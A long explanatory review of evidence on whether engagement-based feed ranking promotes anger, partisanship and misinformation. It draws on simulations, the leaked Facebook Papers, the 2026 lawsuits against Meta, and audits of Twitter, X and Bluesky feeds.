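The ten articles in that model never change, but people on a real platform see how their posts perform and adjust what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. A feed could therefore make public information worse even if it didn't change any reader's beliefs.

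If a local news page's careful reports on the council reach 500 people and its angry ones reach 5,000, the editor might start writing more angry ones, which followers who use a chronological feed would also see. An experiment that moved some users to a chronological feed for three months would miss this change, because both groups would see the angrier posts. Clementson thinks this is how small effects on readers' beliefs in such experiments can coexist with serious risks to the information everyone depends on. Clementson makes this case by argument, in a commentary.

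*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of creators who compete to have a platform recommend their work. They can put effort into quality or into tricks such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Readers dislike the tricks and skip anything that isn't worth their time on balance. A creator who uses many tricks therefore has to supply enough quality to keep people reading, so tricks and quality tend to occur together. The researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data.

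Competition pushes creators to keep adding tricks, which reduce what readers gain from the quality of posts. Readers can end up worse off than if the platform had picked posts at random, because tricks win no extra exposure under random recommendation. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can also leave the platform with less engagement than ranking by quality would, although a real platform has no direct way to measure quality.

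Clickbait may not always increase engagement. In *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026), 203 adults rated mock social media posts and said they would be less likely to like, comment on or share the ones written as clickbait. This is weak evidence about real feeds, because people are poor judges of what they will do when scrolling in everyday life.

Twitter data challenge the supply argument more seriously. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the January 6th attack on the Capitol got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Candidates still wrote mostly about the economy and health care, and even those who gained most from divisive subjects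 were no more likely to raise them. This is partly because the gain shrank as a candidate kept returning to the same subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' concerns because they need to look in touch.

So people who post do not simply chase reactions. Still, the study looked at subjects rather than tone, and the research Narayanan cites found that American politicians became less civil as incivility drew more attention. Some political parties also told Facebook that they had changed their messages to suit its ranking. Candidates also have an unusual reason for restraint, because they answer to voters and a page that earns money from views does not. Ranking can also make what readers see worse even if nobody changes what they post, because it can win more followers for accounts that were already divisive.

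### A simulated platform without engagement ranking

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested whether removing ranking would reduce these problems on a simulated platform with 500 users. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each user, using a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

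The simulated users sorted themselves by party, with roughly 92% of follows going to users in the same political group. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80% of all the followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

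The program used a simple kind of engagement-based ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg present these results as arising without recommendation algorithms. Half of each user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow, and the program filled that half with posts that already had many reposts. A second version is a better test of their claim because it filled that half with the newest posts instead. The most-followed user then had 56 followers on average, down from 203. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means that one user has them all, inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Reposts remained very uneven, with a Gini score of 0.73, down from 0.94.

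The partisan clusters did not weaken, and the link between strong views and influence grew. Larooij and Törnberg guess that extreme posts stand out more when nothing filters the posts around them. They trace the clusters to reposting. A user sees a stranger's post because a friend reposted it, follows the stranger, and then sees more of what the stranger writes and reposts. If people repost what stirs their emotions and favours their side, they build partisan networks however the feed is ordered.

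Other changes to the feed did little better. Showing users more posts from the opposing side had hardly any effect, because they kept reposting and following their own side. Favouring posts that software scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning reduced clustering the most, although about 87% of follows were still within the same group. It also weakened the link between strong views and influence, but concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

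### How much to blame ranking

If the simulation is a fair guide, ranking by popularity accounts for a good part of the inequality in attention but none of the partisan clustering. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of older and simpler models, also describes several in which people come to hear mainly their own views without any filtering, and one in which algorithms that match people with agreeable opinions then strengthen the effect. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) describes a model in which filtering keeps together mixed groups that would otherwise have split up.

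Ranking can still promote hostility, as in the worked example, where the insult ranked above the holiday photo because of the weight given to replies. A chronological feed has no such weight. People would still follow their own side and might see plenty of insults reposted by friends, but the platform would not be favouring the insults over the photos. Changing the weights is therefore more likely to reduce hostility in feeds than to get left and right to mix.

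Partisan clusters formed on the simulated platform even without engagement ranking. Whether they would also form without it on Facebook depends on how closely Facebook's users resemble the simulated ones, and changing a single assumption about people can reverse a result. For example, when simulated people in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) only move towards the opinions they see, the worst a curated feed can do is keep them in moderately different groups and hide the disagreement. The uncurated feed polarizes them most if they can also recoil from opinions far from their own.

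Choices that look trivial can change the results of simulations that use language models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a social media simulation with its users described in bullet points and again with the same users described in prose. They measured how far users interacted with people who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rewording shifted this measure by 0.19 with GPT-5.2 but made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and got the same broad patterns, which is reassuring about the clusters, but they did not repeat their tests of the alternative feeds.

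The same team had proposed a sensible rule in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). A simulation needs only modest checks if it is used to suggest a hypothesis, stronger ones if it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest if it is used to set policy. By that standard, Larooij and Törnberg have given researchers a good reason to study reposting, but a company couldn't use their results to argue that its ranking is harmless. Their simulated users may also be too polite to show much about how ranking treats insults. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists difficulty in reproducing toxic behaviour among the known weaknesses of such simulations.

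Simulated users have so far been only partly checked against real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that included researchers at Meta, simulated 13,835 users and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving the news up the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching celebrities to it. The team compared its results for adding news with a study of real people, and the two agreed on the direction of the effect. It did not report a similar check for moving news up the feed, which is the result that bears on ranking.

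## What the companies' own documents show

Facebook can run A/B tests on real users instead of simulating them. The public saw some of the results in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed a large collection of internal research notes, slides and staff discussions. The Wall Street Journal reported on them first, in a series called the Facebook Files. A group of 17 news organisations then obtained the redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers had given Congress, and these became known as the Facebook Papers. Much of the material concerns the 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

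### Falling activity and a month to set the weights

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and for years they had been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using the site. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem.

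In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's account of the change, Hagey and Horwitz compare this worry with the reason Mark Zuckerberg gave in public. In January 2018 he announced that the feed would favour exchanges with friends and family, because research had found them better for people's well-being than passive watching. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, citing an "ethical duty" to users and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

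In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's report on the internal notes, Metz writes that staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They based them partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used predictions of how much more people would post after each kind of reaction, which they drew from experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments.

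A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment counted as significant if it had roughly five different words. The company then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

With these numbers, the invented political insult from the previous section outscores the invented holiday photo. If the chances of a like and a reply stay the same and every reply is long enough to be significant, the photo scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.25 and the insult scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.64. If the insult came from a stranger, the discount would lower its score to 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19, and the photo would come first again. But the discount may not apply if a friend reshares the insult and the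 user argues with that friend about it.

The surveys showed a possible problem with reshares. Many users put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the research looked quite limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Under the formula, a furious comment and a kind one of the same length each earned 30 points.

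### What staff measured after the launch

In tests in August 2018, staff found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. The two accounts may refer to different tests, or one may refer to time on the whole site and the other to time in the feed.

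Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

The company could adjust MSI quickly when it reduced Facebook use. In April 2018 staff found that relying on the measure was reducing the number of people in India who opened Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed used a mix of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer did much to increase how often people visited. Staff worried about the tone of the feed had to wait much longer for changes.

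### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

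BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local news site Topix 53%. Facebook had warned publishers to expect this, because the change moved friends' posts up and publishers' posts down. Peretti was complaining about which of the publishers' posts still did well.

Facebook's researchers checked the complaint. "Does Facebook reward outrage?", an internal memo from November 2018, reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. A look at 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo compared the feed to fast food, which sells well in the short run but does more harm later. The correlation doesn't show that MSI was to blame, because a story about race or crime might attract both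 clicks and angry comments under any ranking. But a publisher watching its own numbers would have had a reason to provoke people.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries had made the same complaint to the company in stronger terms. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed this to the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

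Parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. But admitting to a more negative campaign is unflattering, and parties in several countries and an American publisher with different interests gave much the same account. Figures from outside the company are less useful. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the ranking changed, during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

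American Republicans had nearly the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, believed the talk of a healthier platform was a pretext for showing people fewer conservative posts. He and two Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to object. By Parscale's account, the executives said the changes were meant to counter misinformation. Facebook therefore had a political reason to be careful about any later fix that would reduce the reach of partisan posts.

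### Fixes the company adopted and refused

Data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which they found were unusually likely to contain misinformation, hostility and violent material. In April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. The data scientist reasoned that harmful posts can spread this way before the company has time to catch them.

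Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along the chain of reshares. A post that a user would have scrolled past might therefore appear near the top because the user's friends were likely to argue over it. In early tests, weakening this effect for posts about politics and health helped reduce the spread of false material. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020, when it was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

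Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to go further. In an April 2020 memo about the briefing, she told colleagues that he didn't think the company could apply the change broadly. He was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is one manager's summary of a meeting, and it doesn't describe an outright refusal. But the condition meant that a fix could be rejected for lowering the same measure that staff were complaining about.

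In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits, an argument staff had been making for about two years.

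### The angry emoji

The weight on anger, the best-known detail in the leak, predates the 2018 change. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, in 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, on the theory that posts which drew many of these reactions kept people on the site. The company kept the same value in the MSI formula.

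People may click the "angry" reaction because they find a post vile, or because they share its author's anger about something else. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (Cho, 2022), drawing on the Post's reporting, says staff found that "angry" was the least used of the emojis but appeared much more often on political and health misinformation, low-quality political news and hostile posts. The extra weight therefore boosted posts that other Facebook teams were trying to reduce.

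In December 2019 Facebook still gave all emoji reactions the same weight, although staff had proposed changing this. One employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In 2020 Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points. In a July planning document, staff wrote about consulting the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In September they announced that the weight would go to zero around 1 October.

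Cho reports that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the weight of the anger reaction reached zero, but gives no figures. The planned October changes also altered the weights of other reactions and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so the anger weight may not explain the whole decrease. Even so, this is more direct evidence about ranking than the parties' complaints, because the company changed the weights and saw a difference in people's feeds.

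### Test accounts and extreme groups

Facebook's researchers also created accounts for invented people to see what the system would recommend. One was "Carol Smith", a conservative mother from Wilmington, North Carolina, who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers among powerful people. The account had never shown any interest in QAnon. Facebook also recommended groups that broke its own rules.

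Another account belonged to an invented user in Kerala, in southern India. The researcher following it reported seeing "more images of dead people in the past three weeks" than in their whole life.

One account can show that the system would recommend such things to a user with ordinary interests, but not how many real users had the same experience. The Carol Smith test also had no comparison with a feed that made no recommendations, and it gives little evidence of whether real users joined the groups. Facebook's staff could find out, because the company had records of what millions of actual users saw and joined.

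### The company's reply, and what the leak leaves out

Facebook disputed what the documents seemed to show. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since earlier versions of the ranking already considered likes, comments and shares. She said that MSI was based on considerable internal and external research and that the company had tested three versions on some users before launch. The survey of 69,000 people supports her claim about research, but a short test on some users would have missed a slow change in what parties and publishers chose to post.

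Facebook's own data scientists claimed that the company's 2018 ranking change made political posts and news on the site worse. In a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021), the company said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." It added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political polarization in general, but it doesn't rebut the data scientists' narrower claim. Old divisions may even have made angry posts more likely to draw comments.

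Backstrom argued more convincingly that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find those exploits. Many of the most critical memos came from that team. That matters when reading them, because people whose job is to find problems will mostly write about problems. Facebook was also open to such work, so there was much more evidence to leak than there would have been at a company that had never studied the question.

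The public record is also selective, because Haugen chose what to copy, lawyers redacted it, and journalists chose what to report. When Gizmodo later published some of the files, it left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company. Cameron and colleagues call the result unfiltered but "fragmented". The files also mix experiments with opinion. In a 2018 slide deck titled "Is Ranking Good?", for example, an employee argued that ranking gives people little reason not to add friends they don't care about, since those friends' dull posts will rarely appear. As a result, the employee argued, friendship on the site comes to mean less, people share fewer personal things, and bad posts can spread through more connections. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

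How the documents were selected matters less for some uses than for others. A single authentic memo can establish that staff had warned of a problem by a certain date, or that an executive had been shown a particular fix. By that standard the record against Facebook is strong, since by November 2018 its staff had described the incentive to provoke people. Estimating how much angrier the change made politics in Poland would require a representative sample of posts and a way to rule out the effects of everything else happening there, but Facebook's researchers had interviews with political parties.

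### Project Mercury

The Facebook Files also covered Instagram. One in five teenagers had told the company's researchers that it made them feel worse about themselves. Among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made the feeling worse. Both figures rely on the teenagers' own judgement of what caused their feelings. The reports led a group of state attorneys general to investigate, and the lawsuits that followed forced the company, renamed Meta in October 2021, to hand over more documents.

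Some of the companies' internal documents became public in November 2025, in filings from US school districts' lawsuit against Meta and other social media companies. The filings describe a Meta study code-named Project Mercury. It began in 2019 to measure how apps affect polarization, news habits, well-being and daily social life, according to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes the internal finding that people who left for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely and comparing themselves less with others.

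The filing alleges that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the findings, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. An employee privately insisted that the conclusions were valid, according to Carrier Management (2025). Meta has said publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, as reported in HackerNoon's *meta accused of burying research that linked facebook usage to teen depression*.

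The objection about media coverage has some merit. Participants know they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also short, and people may enjoy a break from something they would miss after a month. However, researchers can reduce these problems, for example by asking participants beforehand what they expect and by running a longer trial. If Meta doubted the result, the way to settle it was to run a better study.

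The school districts' lawyers call Mercury causal evidence, but that is accurate only if Meta chose at random who would stop using Facebook. The lawyers also had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging lines. According to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, the filing accuses Meta of telling Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite its own research. Mercury alone is weak support for that accusation, since the quoted finding is about people who stopped using Facebook and doesn't single out girls or Instagram.

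### The 2026 trials

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young users therefore based their cases on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. Court findings about these features are only indirect evidence of whether the ranking favours hostile posts.

The first big trial in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before it began. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the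 judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta filed an appeal in July. Google said it would appeal too. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. The verdict doesn't contradict that, because the jury had to decide only what had contributed to one woman's troubles.

A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

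The largest case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026 and ended without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, the first to go to trial of the 29 states that had sued Meta together, accused the company of deliberately designing its apps to addict children and hiding the danger. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the jury was only advisory and the judge would have made the final ruling. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company cared most about how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record.

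On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion, roughly 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle with 47 states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta also agreed to a firm daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on showing like counts, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). These measures restrict how long and how often children use the apps, but they do not change the weights in the ranking formula. Because the case ended early, no court decided whether the states had interpreted Meta's research correctly.

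New Mexico won a much larger judgment in October, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case. That case arose from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and Meta says it will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The case has some bearing on Meta's public statements about its feeds. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects that included hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy.

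Thousands of claims from other plaintiffs remain. Jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October 2026, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*.

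## Audits of what ranked feeds promote

Researchers outside the companies can find out what a feed promotes without leaked documents. They can copy feeds from the browsers of users who agree to it, or open their own accounts.

### Comparing two feeds

On a site with a chronological option, researchers can collect the ranked and chronological feeds for the same person at the same moment, so the day's news and the accounts the person follows are the same for both. The ranked feed may also include posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, and audits differ in whether they count these.

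Twitter was able to compare ranked and chronological timelines on a scale that no outsider has matched. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the chronological timeline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Ferenc Huszár, Sofia Ira Ktena and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, used that group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of elected politicians' tweets. In Canada, the increase was 43% for Liberals and 167% for Conservatives. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied, with Germany the exception. They found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

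Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right gained more reach. Supporters who share a politician's tweets and opponents who argue in the replies both add to engagement, so greater reach doesn't necessarily mean greater approval. The data also come from 2020, before Elon Musk bought Twitter and changed the ranking several times.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

Politicians write only a small part of what people see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited tweets from all kinds of accounts in the timelines of 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline, while a cover over the page kept them from reading it. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then reviewed the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random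 order. They said what they thought the author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed out-group animosity, meaning hostility toward a political side the author doesn't belong to.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

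| What participants judged | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

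If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations, which would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 77% of the chronological ones. GPT-4 labelled the tweets separately and gave broadly the same results, so the pattern doesn't depend on oversensitive readers.

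People reported more of every emotion the survey covered when they read ranked tweets than when they read chronological ones. Milli and colleagues had expected ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether a change brings users back. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Together, these results are a real example of the gap Kleinberg and colleagues modelled between what holds people's attention and what they say they want, though the gap is clear only for politics.

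The participants were not typical Twitter users. More than half were under 35, compared with a third of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so the audit missed what people saw on their phones. A person who has to answer questions about every tweet also reads more carefully than someone scrolling past.

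In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found that for 51 far-left participants, ranking raised the exposure of far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (uncertainty range 5% to 43%). It seemed to lower the exposure of right-leaning accounts they followed, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. A feed can become angrier without showing people more of their opponents, since like-minded people also write angry posts.

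The other study took place on Bluesky, a network much like X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* describes how researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three ranking systems for two months around the November 2024 election. The system that ranked by engagement promoted more moral outrage and more political posts. Because the researchers wrote the ranking themselves, they knew exactly what it was optimising, whereas outside auditors of Twitter could not.

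### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried an alternative. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ten Twitter had ranked highest, and fewer of them expressed out-group animosity.

Almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading Twitter's selection. So asking people what they want may produce a feed that is more pleasant and agrees with them more.

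Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity, hostile tweets became much rarer and people did not see more tweets from their own side. However, there were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected half of them. People might be happy to read polite tweets from the other side if the pool included them.

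### Replies and values on X

To learn what people want, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about their values rather than about individual tweets. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users rated how much 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, mattered to them. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

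For each person, the researchers compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by importance to the person and one by how much the feed favoured posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 means the orderings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30, but the ranking's choices among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's values. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but may not exist for Republicans.

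Epstein and colleagues found that the ranking favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and pushed down posts about caring, dependability and concern for other people. News coverage called the promoted posts "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke, but the study didn't measure anger or provocation, and only some posts that praise tradition are written to provoke. The pattern is consistent with the results of Huszár and colleagues, and with those of Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, who measured feed content in a later experiment on X. Both studies found that ranking promoted conservative material.

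Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. People generally liked or reposted posts that expressed values they shared, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41, but the correlation for replies was only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the system could learn to show them more of those posts, giving them more to argue with.

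The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies if that share applies to the labelled posts. The researchers say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. A simpler explanation could be that the ranking favoured popular posts, since the posts that drew most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. That could have produced the gap even without any replies from Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most of the engagement in the study was with posts that matched people's values.

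Better support for the reply explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had worked on the ranking. On 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared, Bier wrote that its account of replies was "no longer true". In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier called the system's reply predictions the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier wrote that in July the company had multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The multiplier lifts a friend's post above a stranger's when a user is equally likely to reply to either.

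Bier published no figures, and people who have fixed a product tend to think well of the fix. But the admission that the reply signal had been a problem is credible, since it reflects badly on X. It also agrees with what Bier wrote during the rollout. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he explained that the system had lacked data on which users followed each other, which made the replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in one user's feed after the change. That count covers only one feed and doesn't measure how angry the posts were.

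X has kept changing how it counts replies. In the weights it published in August, a reply counted 10 times as much as a like, down from 27. By December it had created labels for posts that fish for replies, and its code describes those posts as getting no credit for the replies they attract. Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that this rule was switched on. Epstein and colleagues' audit therefore describes X as it was in autumn 2024, and nobody outside the company has published a comparable audit since the July change.

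### False news and unreliable sources

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These findings are mostly evidence about what users choose to share, although people often cite the first as evidence against ranking algorithms. The stories date from 2006 to 2017, and Twitter did not rank its timeline until February 2016. For most of that period, false stories spread faster in chronological feeds because users chose to pass them on. The gap remained after the researchers removed automated accounts, so those accounts weren't responsible for it.

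In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) used a simulation to test whether ranking worsens the spread of misinformation. They rebuilt a small version of the ranking system Twitter published in 2023, and trained and tested it on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They classed a tweet as low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable sources, and as high-credibility if it linked to a mainstream news outlet.

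Despite the paper's title, low-credibility tweets received on average about a third as many views on the real platform as tweets that linked to mainstream news. Li and Gao argue that the low-credibility tweets still did better than they should have. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility tweets, and 46% on high-credibility ones. Li and Gao regard a reply as a sign of thought because it takes more effort than a click. The ranking formula adds all engagement together, so a tweet with enough likes and retweets can rise even if it gets few replies.

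In the simulation, holding back tweets that the system predicted would draw few replies or quotes reduced low-credibility tweets' share of all exposure by about 3% to 8%, depending on how strict the rule was. But about three-quarters of the 2,083 combinations of weights tested increased the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets, and the lower reply weight that X adopted in 2026 made no clear difference.

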